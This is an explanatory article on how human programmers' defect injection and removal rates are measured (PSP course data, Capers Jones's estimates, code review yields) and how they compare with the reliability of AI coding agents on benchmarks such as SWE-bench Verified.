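# Human programmers' error rates and the reliability of AI coding agents

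## What counts as an error, and when it is counted

By the late 1960s, the software industry routinely judged a program's quality by its defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC), according to Fenton and Neil's *Software metrics* (1999). Such figures are now also used in judging coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps with tools such as an editor and a test runner. Anyone deciding how far to rely on an agent would like to know whether it makes more mistakes than a professional programmer. That comparison requires a human baseline, which is human performance measured on the same task and used as the standard for the AI system.

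A common comparison between AI agents and human programmers counts their errors at different stages. SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 Python tasks from real open-source projects, gives an agent a description of a problem and then runs automated tests on the patch (the set of changed lines) that the agent submits. The human solution is the patch that the project accepted, often after its author had revised it and colleagues had commented on it, so some of its errors had usually been removed before the comparison. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that it does not compare the two under equal conditions, because the models had one attempt whereas human developers mostly iterate with feedback.

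Within one attempt, an agent typically reads files, edits them, runs tests and edits again before it submits anything. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) replayed thousands of successful runs and traced each block of the final patch to the step in which the agent wrote it. Debugging leftovers rarely remain in a successful patch. Of the 3,987 blocks on SWE-bench Verified that the task's tests did not need, only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code or reproducing the bug.

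Some newer tests also let models revise their first answer. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks and reported failures back to them. With this feedback, the strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions.

### One bug fix at four checkpoints

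People use "error" and "bug" for several different things. *Facing the Facts* (2008) separates them: a person makes an error, the error creates a defect in the program, and the defect may cause many failures in use or none. Watts Humphrey developed the Personal Software Process (PSP) in 1993 as a method for programmers to measure and improve their own work. *The Personal Software Process (PSP) Body of Knowledge, Version 1.0* (Pomeroy-Huff, Mullaney and colleagues, 2005) defines a defect broadly, as anything in the code, design or requirements that has to change before people can properly develop, enhance or use the program.

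An imaginary case shows how much an error count depends on when the errors are counted. A hotel's booking program rejects 29 February as an arrival date, and a programmer writes a 17-line fix, about the average size of the human patches in METR's sample. Her first version has five defects. She misspells a variable name and reverses one comparison. Her new check treats 2100 as a leap year. She overlooks a copy of the old faulty check in the code that handles departures. The fix also fails for guests whose time zone puts them on a different date from the hotel.

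All five are present at the first checkpoint, the draft, before anyone has corrected anything. A human error rate here is an injection rate, the number of defects the programmer creates per unit of work, usually per KLOC. It is hard to observe because the programmer corrects the misspelling within seconds and reverses the comparison when her own test fails, and neither slip necessarily leaves a trace in the project's records. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues warn in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories* that the stored versions of a program's files, on which much research relies, give an incomplete and imprecise account of how the code changed. Even teams that log their mistakes may start late. In the projects covered by *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), developers logged a mistake as a defect if they discovered it after marking the task as done.

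Three defects reach the second checkpoint, the submission. On many projects this is a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared code base. According to GitHub's documentation, *Pull requests*, each request has a page showing the changed lines, the automated test results and the reviewers' discussion. So far only the author and her tools have corrected the work. One human error rate at this point is first-pass failure, the share of submissions that need correction before the project can accept them. An agent's benchmark patch also counts as a submission at this checkpoint. Authors can open a pull request early and mark it as a draft, which GitHub will not merge, so a fair count would start when the author marks it as ready for review.

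A reviewer notices the error with the year 2100, and the programmer corrects it. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes, then merges the fix. The merged change is the third checkpoint, and it still contains two defects. Both are escaped defects, meaning that they passed a check and someone may find them later. An error rate at this checkpoint reflects what both the author and the reviewer missed. One way to estimate it is to count follow-up fixes, which are later changes that repair a fault in a merged one. But a merge does not prove that a second person approved the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, found that in the project airbytehq/airbyte someone other than the author had approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests. The project still merged 152 of them, mostly because authors merged their own.

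Tests of the whole system before release find the problem with departures. Only the time-zone defect remains at the fourth checkpoint, the released program. When a guest runs into it, the programmer has to reopen work she thought was finished, and the effort this takes is called rework. An error rate measured at this point depends on the programmer, the reviewer and the testers. Her error count for this one fix can correctly be given as five, three, two or one, depending on the checkpoint at which the errors are counted.

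In real projects the spread can be far wider. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a program of 22,444 lines in which in-house testing found 110 defects and users reported 2 after release. That is 4.90 defects per KLOC in testing and 0.089 after release, a 55-fold difference for the same code, though the second figure is rough because it rests on only two defects. The paper compares its results with a mean of 5.9 defects per KLOC for Java projects, from a review of 57 earlier studies, but notes that the review does not consistently specify whether the figure refers to defects found in testing or after release. If 5.9 is taken as "the human error rate", it could be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction.

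### Per line, per change, per task, per hour

The same count also looks different depending on what one divides it by. Four denominators are in common use: lines of code, changes, tasks and hours. Two simple identities connect three of them:

defects per change = defects per line × lines per change

defects per hour = defects per line × lines per hour

Nobody can convert a rate per line into either of the other rates without knowing the size of the changes or the speed of the work. This matters for agents because their changes tend to be larger. Goel and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's patch. Suppose a programmer and an agent each leave one defect in a fix. The programmer changes 17 lines in two hours, and the agent changes 40 lines in ten minutes (the times are invented).

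| Denominator | Programmer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per change | 1 | 1 |
| Defects per KLOC | 59 | 25 |
| Defects per hour of work | 0.5 | 6 |

The agent's error rate is less than half the human's when measured per line, the same per change, and twelve times as high per hour. The rate per change is probably the most useful to a maintainer who has to read and decide on each change, but the maintainer will also want to know how many changes are coming.

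Even the rate per line depends on which lines are counted. In the same study, 61% of the agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were to test files, which check the program but do not run as part of it. Excluding test files lowered the ratio of changed lines from 2.33 to 1.09, which would remove most of the agent's apparent advantage per line in the table. The programming language also matters. Fenton and Neil point out that a line of assembly language, which is close to machine instructions, is not comparable in effort, functionality or complexity to a line in a high-level language. Tools that generate code can inflate the line count further.

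Benchmarks for agents mostly report the share of tasks passed, which cannot be converted into a count of defects. A patch counts as one failure whether the tests catch one defect or ten, and it passes if the tests miss all its defects. A 20% failure rate therefore does not mean one defect in every five changes, or any particular number of defects per thousand lines of code.

Measures with the same name can also have different denominators. *Facing the Facts* uses "defect injection rate" to mean the percentage of work that is defective. RIT's *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of university course slides, divides the defects that arise in one phase of a project by the size of the product. Pomeroy-Huff and colleagues have programmers track defects injected both per unit of size and per hour. An injection rate of 5 could mean five per cent of the work, five defects per thousand lines of code or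 five defects per hour.

### Why every count is a count of defects found

The harder problem lies in the numerator. Nobody can count a defect that nobody has found. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the relation in one line:

defects found = defect content × effectiveness

Defect content is the number of defects in the program when checking starts, and effectiveness is the share of them that the checking finds. The number found depends on both, so a low count can mean that the program had few defects or that the checking missed many. If two programs each contain 100 defects, a team whose checks catch half will report 50 and a team whose checks catch a fifth will report 20. The second team's program will be worse in use despite its lower count, because 80 defects remain in it, compared with 50 in the first.

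Effectiveness in this sense equals removal yield, the share of the defects present at a step that the step finds and removes, provided that every defect found is also fixed. It has the same weakness, because the defects present include those still hidden. In practice, people wait and add the defects found later. The RIT slides give an invented example of a project with 166 known defects, 18 of which were found only after release. The design phase found 16 of the 48 defects then present, a yield of 33%. But 11 of those 48 were found only after release. If the product had never been used, those 11 would not have been counted, and the same design phase would have had a calculated yield of 16 out of 37, or 43%.

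Fenton and Neil report on two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all of the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that the modules with many recorded faults may have been tested thoroughly, which removed the faults, while those with few recorded faults were tested little. On this evidence, a high fault density before release was more likely a sign of extensive testing than of poor quality. They had no data on testing effort, so they could not confirm this explanation, and they do not claim that the pattern holds everywhere.

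After release, users find the errors, so the number found depends on how many users there are. Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, had unusually good data from telephone apps made by the company Avaya. Crashes of the Android app rose almost in proportion to its number of new users. On the iOS app they rose with the power 1.6 of that number, so twice as many new users came with about three times as many crashes. A release with no users has no crashes, whatever its quality. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) makes the same point about individual defects, which get many reports when many people reach them and none when no one does.

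In June 2021 a few engineers on a mailing list about system safety argued over the standard measure, defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Martyn Thomas was looking for data on how many defects programmers introduce, and had cited Humphrey's figures from more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers. Jones (2021), in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, objected that defects per KLOC is meaningless without usage data, because software can have a rate of zero when it has no users and a high rate when it has millions. He added that the heading in Humphrey's table should say "detected" defects, and asked how much effort had gone into detecting them, since a program that nobody checks will show zero defects per KLOC.

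Martyn Thomas (2021) thought that this conflated two questions, because how often people use a program after release has no bearing on how many defects its developers introduced and then found later in development. He accepted that counts of those defects do not give the defect density of delivered code, since many defects are found only in use or never. He also recalled an analysis of IBM mainframe logs in which many hidden defects became apparent only after tens of thousands of hours of use. Jones answered that finding a defect always takes some form of usage, during development or afterwards. Thomas then brought up a review of the engine-control software of Chinook helicopters, in which a contractor found 486 anomalies in 18% of the code and then stopped. Jones asked whether anyone had recorded how long it took to find them.

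Jones seems right about the principle, and Thomas seems right that the missing information differs by checkpoint. Before release it is the effort that went into review and testing, and after release it is the number of users. But "meaningless" is too strong for a stable team that checks similar programs the same way every year. The effectiveness of its checks should stay roughly constant, so a change in the count would reflect a change in the code. There is little reason to assume equal effectiveness when comparing two companies, or people with agents. The evidence on people is also thinner than its frequent citation suggests. Roderick Chapman, who had taken and later taught the PSP course, explained on the list that Humphrey's figures came from the course's exercises, which were small programs written by individuals and so showed no effects of scale or teamwork. Thomas replied that there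 is very little published data on how many faults programmers inject or deliver.

A fair comparison of humans and agents therefore requires the same checkpoint, similar tasks and similar checking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It proposes sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a test of general ability, but a comparison on code needs professional programmers. Similar checking is harder to arrange, even within one project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviewed pull requests in the same repositories and found that humans alone had reviewed 25.21% of the human submissions but only 8.08% of the agent ones. AI reviewers took part in reviewing the rest. If human and AI reviewers notice different things, the recorded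 number of faults will differ even when the code is equally good. An agent's single submission should be compared with the version the programmer first sent for review, which in the booking example had three defects, rather than with the merged version, which had two.

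## How many defects programmers create, and how many they catch themselves

Most of what researchers know about errors in programmers' drafts comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), because few programmers outside it have recorded the mistakes that nobody else saw. Humphrey's employer, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, taught the method to working developers through a fixed set of programming exercises.

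A PSP programmer works on each program in phases: planning, design, design review, coding, code review, compiling and unit testing. Compiling translates the code for the machine and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Unit tests check her piece of code on its own. For every defect, she logs its type, the phase where it arose, the phase where she removed it and the minutes she spent finding and fixing it. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) explains that the phases are accounting categories. Once code has entered unit test, all further work on it counts as unit-test time, even rewriting it.

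In the booking example, the programmer reversed a comparison and noticed when her test failed. Her log would list a "function" defect, the PSP's type for faulty logic, injected in coding and removed in unit test, with a fix time of perhaps 14 minutes. The log would not include the variable name that she misspelled and corrected within seconds. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) reports that the course counted a defect only if the programmer found it after finishing the phase that produced it. PSP injection rates therefore leave out the slips that people correct as they type.

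### Where the figure of 120.8 comes from

Humphrey (1996), in *Introduction to the Personal Software Process*, wrote that experienced engineers typically inject about 50 to 250 defects per thousand lines of code. People more often quote his mean of 120.8, sometimes without saying how he obtained it. *Are You a Superprogrammer?* (2015), an online article for engineers, turns this mean into a "12% error rate" and illustrates it with a paragraph in which 12% of the words are wrong. The illustration exaggerates the error rate, because a line of code usually contains several words and symbols, and one wrong symbol is enough for a defect.

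The primary table is in Humphrey's 2004 column "The Quality Attitude", which the Software Engineering Institute (2009) reprinted in a collection. The table covers more than 8,000 programs by 810 developers.

| Developers | Average defects injected per KLOC |
|---|---|
| All 810 | 120.8 |
| Best quarter | 61.9 |
| Best 10% | 28.9 |
| Best 1% | 11.2 |

These averages imply a rate of about 140 for the remaining three quarters. Each developer wrote ten programs as exercises for the PSP course. Roderick Chapman told Thomas on the mailing list that he had asked Humphrey to publish the full data set, but that the SEI was never inclined to, partly because personal data is private under the PSP.

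Totals from the same courses suggest a lower rate. Shrikanth and colleagues analysed publicly available records of 1,356 developers who took the course between 1995 and 2006, probably including many of Humphrey's 810. They injected 92,364 design and coding defects in 13,560 programs, or 6.8 per program. A typical exercise took 100 to 200 lines, which would make the rate 34 to 68 per KLOC. In *Sweet Predictability*, a Dr. Dobb's article drawn from his 2005 book, Humphrey reports 28,598 defects in 3,240 of the later exercises by 810 developers. That is 8.8 per program, or 44 to 88 per KLOC at the same lengths.

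The programs may have been shorter than that, or the difference may come from how the rates were averaged. If Humphrey averaged the developers' individual rates, a few people with short and very faulty programs would raise the result. He does not explain the calculation in the column. In the later article he gives "100 or more" defects per KLOC, and 100 is a convenient round figure, though it may be somewhat high.

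### Differences between programmers

The best 1% of Humphrey's 810 developers, a group of eight people, injected less than a tenth as many defects per line as the average developer. Some of that gap may reflect how carefully people kept their logs, because a programmer who forgets to log her defects looks the same in the data as one who makes none. Of 94 engineers whose records Vallespir and Nichols examined, two had logged no defects in three programs.

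During a large data-entry job, Humphrey made 1.74 errors per thousand keystrokes. His C++ code averaged 17 keystrokes per line, so at that rate typing errors alone would have caused about 29.5 defects per KLOC, slightly more than the best 10% of developers logged for defects of all kinds. Those developers must have typed more accurately than he did or corrected most of their typing errors before the phase ended.

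Shrikanth and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of defects between developers with at least three years of experience and those with less. The correlation between speed and coding defects was about zero. Programs in C# and Visual Basic had fewer defects than programs in C, C++ or Java, though the researchers could only guess why. Developers who introduced more defects also tended to have more left to remove in testing, with a median correlation of 0.6 across tasks and languages.

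### What programmers find in their own work

Vallespir and Nichols give the most detailed account of self-correction. They started with 133 people who had completed an eight-exercise version of the course between October 2005 and January 2010. After removing faulty records and keeping only programs in Java, C#, C++ and C, they had 92 engineers left. They used the last three exercises, in which the engineers applied the complete PSP, and averaged over individuals so that someone with many defects would not dominate the result.

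On average, an engineer introduced 46.4% of their defects during design and 52.4% during coding. The design share is lower in Humphrey's totals (33%) and in those of Shrikanth and colleagues (18%). The early exercises did not ask for a written design, so developers may have logged many design mistakes as coding defects.

The next table shows where the engineers found their defects and how long they took to find and fix each one.

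| | Design review | Coding | Code review | Compiling | Unit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of design defects found | 53.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Share of coding defects found | – | – | 62.0% | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| Minutes per design defect | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 | too few data | 23.0 |
| Minutes per coding defect | – | – | 1.9 | 1.5 | 14.4 |

In these personal reviews, the engineer rereads her own work against a checklist of her usual mistakes, looking for one kind at a time. Vallespir and Nichols advise her to print the code, take a break of between an hour and a day before reviewing it, and read no more than 200 lines an hour. In their data, the two reviews together found about six in ten of all recorded defects. Abrahamsson and Kautz (2002), in *The Personal Software Process*, found a weaker effect in Denmark, where reviews took about 10% of the effort and removed almost a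 third of the defects, though testing time still fell by half.

Nearly a quarter of the recorded defects remained until unit test. The true share must be higher, because the course ended with unit test and any defects still undiscovered were not counted. Vallespir and Nichols therefore assumed that unit test finds half of the defects that reach it. On that assumption, about 38 of every 100 defects injected reach unit test and 19 remain afterwards. Vallespir and Nichols also cite an industry estimate that unit test finds only about 30%. At that rate, roughly 50 of every 100 would reach unit test and about 35 would remain.

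A coding defect took seven times as long to find and fix in unit test as in code review. But this ratio counts the time to find a defect in a review as zero, since the engineer is looking straight at it, and so it leaves out the hours of reading. When Vallespir and Nichols divided all the time spent in a phase by the defects removed there, code review cost 27.7 minutes per defect and unit test 38.9, only 1.4 times as much. Design review, at 41.8 minutes, was slightly dearer than unit test. The defects were also different ones, and those that survive to unit test may be harder to fix at any stage. Personal review still looks worthwhile on these figures, but the saving per defect is much smaller than sevenfold. (Whether the cost of repair keeps rising after release is disputed.)

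Individuals differ widely around all these averages. The mean share of coding defects found in code review was 62%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. An engineer who catches a third of her coding mistakes this way and one who catches nine in ten are both within one standard deviation of the mean.

### How far the exercises resemble real work

The people in the courses were mostly professionals. Shrikanth and colleagues report that instructors taught 361 of 373 classes in industry, at companies that included Boeing and Microsoft. The work was less typical, since most exercises were small statistical programs that a developer could finish in an afternoon, with the formulas and test cases supplied. Instructors told developers not to use library procedures (ready-made code for common jobs), because the course needed a measurable amount of code and defects. Developers had no old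 code to understand and no customer whose needs they could misunderstand, so whole classes of mistakes could hardly occur. The programs also didn't have to be fit for production, and developers often ran only the minimum tests.

The developers also kept their own records. Instructors reviewed each student's data and compared it with classmates' data. Shrikanth and colleagues cite a check of 89 programs by ten developers, in which about 5% of the data were wrong, mostly because of calculation or copying errors. Such a check would be unlikely to reveal defects that programmers never recorded.

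Syntax errors, such as typing slips, missing punctuation and wrongly formed instructions, are the clearest reason to discount the old figures. In an analysis of the same 2005 to 2010 courses (Nichols, Tasistro and colleagues, 2012, *TSP Symposium 2012 Proceedings*), they made up 40.3% of coding defects (95% confidence interval 34% to 47%). Faulty logic came second, at 26.4%. An editor that checks syntax continuously marks most syntax errors while the programmer is still typing. Such editors already existed, but instructors told students to switch the feature off so that there would be more defects to find in review and compiling. If a programmer injects 100 defects per KLOC and about half arise in coding, removing the syntax errors eliminates roughly 21 defects per KLOC.

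A better editor would help much less with design defects. Vallespir and Nichols (2011), in *Analysis of Design Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, classed 46.6% of them as faulty logic and only 6.0% as syntax. Code can be syntactically valid and still do the wrong thing, as when the booking program's check treated 2100 as a leap year.

Data on how many defects programmers introduce in real projects are scarce. The newest substantial set appears to be the one in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020), which covers 35 projects at three companies that used the Team Software Process, an extension of the PSP to whole teams. Jones and Nichols, describing the same data, date the projects to 2010–2017, so at most part of the data is from after 2015. Nichols gives the defects introduced per hour and the lines produced per hour, and dividing the first by the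 second gives the defects per line.

| Company's field | Design and coding defects per KLOC | Lines read per hour in personal code review | Share of defects present that this review removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 29 | 709 | 14% |
| Business intelligence | 67 | 332 | 25% |
| Design automation | 17 | 126 | 24% |

All three injection rates are well below 120.8, and two are below 30. The companies and the courses counted defects by much the same rule, so the gap probably has other causes. One may be that these developers were unusually disciplined. Nichols points out that teams willing to keep such records and send them to the SEI had already shown a commitment to quality.

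But even these developers caught a far smaller share of their own mistakes in review than the course students did. The industrial yields also count design defects still in the code and defects that nobody had yet found, so the comparable course figure is about 40%. Haste may explain the 14% at the avionics company, where developers read more than three times as fast as the recommended maximum, but not the 24% at the design-automation company, where they kept well within the limit. The students may have reviewed more thoroughly than people do at work because they had just learned the method and their instructors would grade their logs. In all three companies, inspection by colleagues removed a larger share of defects than personal review did.

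Most of the more recent defect counts, such as the one in *Algorithm-driven Development*, cover only what testers found after the developers had finished, so they leave out the defects that developers caught themselves. Little or no published data shows how many defects programmers create when they use today's editors and AI assistants, so every estimate for them relies on older work.

### Capers Jones's defect potentials

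The main alternative to the PSP figures comes from the consultant Capers Jones (not the Derek Jones of the mailing-list argument). He worked at IBM in the 1970s, when the company was counting defects in requirements, designs, code, manuals and repairs. The total from all these sources is a program's "defect potential". IBM also developed the function point, which measures a program's size by what it does for its users instead of by its length.

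*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives an American average of 5.00 defects per function point. Coding accounts for 1.75 of them, design for 1.25, requirements for 1.00, documents for 0.60 and faulty repairs for 0.40. Totals ranged from about 2 in small projects to about 7 in large ones. Converting these figures into defects per line requires assuming how many lines a function point takes, which depends on the programming language. At 50 lines, design and coding together come to 60 defects per KLOC, and at 100 lines they come to 30. Either figure would fit among those of Nichols's three companies.

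The agreement offers limited reassurance because the source of Jones's numbers is unclear. He describes them as approximate averages from more than 13,000 projects and takes the table from a book he co-wrote. In the article, he does not identify the projects or explain how he selected them. He also does not explain how the companies counted the mistakes that programmers found and fixed privately, which matter most for a draft.

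To measure removal, he adds the defects that customers report within 90 days of release to those found earlier. Ninety days can be too short. A contributor to DevelopSense, a website on software testing, describes a company that counted escaped defects for six months, although its customers typically took eighteen months to two years to install an update everywhere. Most of the bug reports arrived after the company stopped counting.

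One of Jones's worked examples also contains an arithmetic error. He assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, but at three of the four test stages he subtracts the new defects from the number remaining instead of adding them. With this corrected, his hypothetical program would reach customers with about 835 defects rather than 613. The error does not affect his table of averages, but it is a reason to treat his figures as an experienced consultant's estimates and not as measurements that others can check.

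His estimates for self-correction are at least in line with the PSP's. He estimates that desk checking, in which programmers read through their own work, removes 25% to 55% of defects, and that unit tests programmers run by hand remove 15% to 50%.

### The chance that a 17-line change is clean

A maintainer usually wants to know how likely a change is to contain any defects. A Poisson model is the simplest way to calculate this from a defect rate per line. It assumes that every line carries the same small risk and that defects occur independently. If m is the expected number of defects, which is the rate per line times the number of lines, the chance of at least one defect is 1 − e<sup>−m</sup>.

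If a programmer injects 100 defects per 1,000 lines of code and an editor catches the 21 that are syntax errors, 79 remain. Drafts of the 17-line booking fix would then contain an average of 79 × 17 / 1,000, or about 1.3, defects, and 26% of them would have none. If about 25 of the original 100 defects survive until unit test and are found there, the average falls to 0.43 and the defect-free share rises to 65%.

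The 65% figure excludes defects that unit testing misses. If testing finds 25 defects per KLOC and that is only half of those present, the code entered testing with 50 per KLOC. This matches Humphrey's own statement in Dr. Dobb's that programs typically enter testing with 50 or more.

| State of a 17-line change | Defects per KLOC | Expected defects | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, all logged defects | 100 | 1.7 | 18% |
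| Draft, without coding syntax errors | 79 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Entering unit test, counting only defects found there | 25 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Entering unit test, if the tests find half | 50 | 0.85 | 43% |
| After unit test, if the tests find half | 25 | 0.43 | 65% |

At the injection rates from Nichols's three companies, between 32% and 75% of drafts would be clean. The share of clean drafts therefore depends as much on the choice of data as on the stage.

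The model also underestimates the share of changes with no defects, because it assumes that defects are spread evenly. For a given average rate, uneven spreading leaves more changes with none. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), estimated that about 80% of defects come from 20% of a program's modules, and that about half of the modules have no defects. As an extreme case, suppose that half of all 17-line changes are so simple that nobody gets them wrong, while the other half carry twice the average risk. The average would still be 1.3 defects per draft, but all of the easy changes and about 7% of the hard ones would have no defects, which makes 53% overall instead of 26%.

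Differences between programmers have the same effect, but a weaker one. At Humphrey's mean of 120.8, the model predicts that 13% of drafts are clean. Calculating the share separately for the best 1% of programmers, the rest of the best 10%, the rest of the best quarter and everyone else gives 17% overall. Most of the clustering probably comes from the code, since some parts of a program are much easier to get wrong than others.

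Boehm and Basili's figure supports the direction of this correction but not its size, because a module is usually much longer than 17 lines, and one with no known defects may still have unknown ones. Fixes to an existing program may also go wrong more often than the model predicts, because they depend on code that someone else may have written years ago, whereas PSP students started from an empty file. The 26% is therefore only a rough guide.

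### Which human figure to set beside an agent

An agent's success rate on a benchmark is most fairly compared with the version that a programmer first sends for review. The agent's patch has usually been tested and revised already, while the 26% is for human drafts that have been neither, so comparing those two figures would favor the agent.

Suppose an agent leaves a defect in half of its 17-line patches (an invented figure). Its patches are then clearly better than professionals' drafts, 74% of which contain at least one defect in the simple model. Whether they are also better than changes that programmers have unit-tested themselves depends on how good those tests are. If the tests find half of the defects, 35% of the changes are still faulty and the agent does worse. If they find only 30%, 63% are faulty and the agent does better. The PSP courses could not measure how good the tests were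 because they ended with unit testing.

Researchers could also compare programmers and agents at the draft stage, and the data would be much easier to collect for agents. PSP students had to stop and write down each mistake, and some evidently did not. An agent's edits and test runs are usually recorded from the first step, so researchers could count the defects it created and then removed, and calculate its injection rate and removal yield as Humphrey did for people.

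## What colleagues find in code review

In the booking example, three defects reached the reviewer, who caught one, a removal yield of 33%. A well-known estimate for real reviews is 60%, but it dates from 1987, when researchers mostly studied slower, more formal reviews than those programmers use now.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Michael Fagan described the formal inspection at IBM in 1976. Zhang (2025) lists its six steps in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a set of university slides on a paper of the same name. An organiser defines the scope and assigns roles. The author presents the code at an overview meeting, and each reviewer then studies it alone with a checklist. At the inspection meeting, the reviewers go through the code together. The author fixes the problems they found, and a final review confirms that none is left. According to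 *The End of Code Review* (2026), the process could take up to 3% of a project's total effort.

The organiser also controls how fast the team reads. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) explains that NASA's guidelines recommend ranges for the number of reviewers, the length of the meeting (under two hours) and the number of pages per hour.

Most teams now use a lighter kind of review, in which reviewers don't have to meet, follow a checklist or keep to a reading speed. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), the paper behind Zhang's slides, describes the practice at Microsoft. The programmer selects the changed files, writes a short description and chooses the reviewers. A tool called CodeFlow emails the reviewers, displays the changes and lets them comment on particular lines. The programmer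 responds, and the reviewers sign off when they are satisfied. GitHub pull requests work in much the same way.

Dropping the meeting probably does little harm. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that in earlier experiments, inspectors could find a substantial number of defects without meeting in person. Even teams that still met often didn't use checklists. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) observed a company with a 90-item checklist that reviewers rarely consulted and some employees had never heard of.

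### What share of the defects an inspection removes

In the *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. They attribute the spread to the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the code, and the share of defects that are easier to find by running the program, such as timing problems. They also report that reviewers who each read from an assigned point of view, such as a tester's or a user's, caught about 35% more defects than reviewers without such direction.

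Boehm and Basili do not explain how the studies behind these figures determined the total number of defects. If the studies counted only the defects that someone eventually found, as is usual, the true yields are lower. For example, a recorded yield of 60% would be a true yield of 40% if a third of all the defects were never found.

Shull and Seaman collected NASA records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, covering requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. The records include how many defects each inspection found but not how many it missed, so they can't be used to calculate yield.

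Boehm and Basili's range still gives a rough idea of what a review does for a small change. In the simple model used earlier for the 17-line fix, a change contains 0.43 defects on average after its author has unit-tested it, if the tests find half of the defects.

| Share of defects the review removes | Expected defects left | Changes with no defects |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.43 | 65% |
| 31% | 0.29 | 75% |
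| 60% | 0.17 | 84% |
| 93% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even at the median yield, about one change in six would still have a defect after review. A lightweight review may well remove fewer defects than an inspection, and nobody seems to have measured its yield on a large scale.

### What reviewers comment on

Researchers have much better data on what lightweight reviews find than on what they miss. Of the 873 programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. They had earlier sorted 570 review comments from 200 discussion threads. Only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security.

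Mäntylä and Lassenius classified findings in the same way for nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and for 23 groups of students. Once they excluded false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned maintainability. These flaws, such as a misleading name or duplicated code, make a program harder to understand or change but do not affect what it does. Similar proportions appear elsewhere:

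| Reviews | Concerning maintainability | Concerning wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nine company reviews (Mäntylä and Lassenius) | 77% | 23% |
| 23 student reviews (Mäntylä and Lassenius) | 85% | 15% |
| 130 inspections (Siy and Votta, false alarms excluded) | 77% | 23% |
| Over 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects | 75% | 25% |

Mäntylä and Lassenius cite the figures from Siy and Votta. The figures in the last row come from *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014), which covers lightweight reviews. The results are surprisingly similar, given how differently these groups worked. One reason for the low share of functional defects is that programmers have often tested their code before review, as they had in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's groups.

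A later paper from Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *The End of Code Review* cites this conclusion and argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection. But the share of comments that concern bugs doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds the only bug in a change and also makes six remarks about style, only 14% of the comments concern bugs, yet the reviewer has caught all of them. The company reviews in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study covered large changes, of 100 to 5,000 lines, and produced an average of 43 findings each. Even if only a quarter of those were functional defects, that would be about ten per review.

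Maintainability flaws also matter in practice. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment with two systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the worse-structured one and 36% longer to fix its errors. Automated tests detect almost none of these flaws, so an agent's patch can pass a benchmark and still need most of the corrections a reviewer would normally request.

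Bacchelli and Bird argue that reviews produce few serious findings because reviewers often do not understand the change well enough. The programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. Of these programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people familiar with a file give different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed.

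With the departures defect in the booking program, for example, the reviewer could read every line of the fix and find nothing wrong, because the overlooked copy of the faulty check is in another file. Comments that would catch such a problem seem uncommon. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the program outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic method missed many such references. Human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, with more of these comments in larger code bases.

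### Tests with known flaws

To measure how many flaws reviewers miss, researchers can give them a program whose flaws are already known. In an experiment published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities, including some that let an attacker send commands to the database through an input field. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the differences between them may partly reflect how readily they report a suspected problem.

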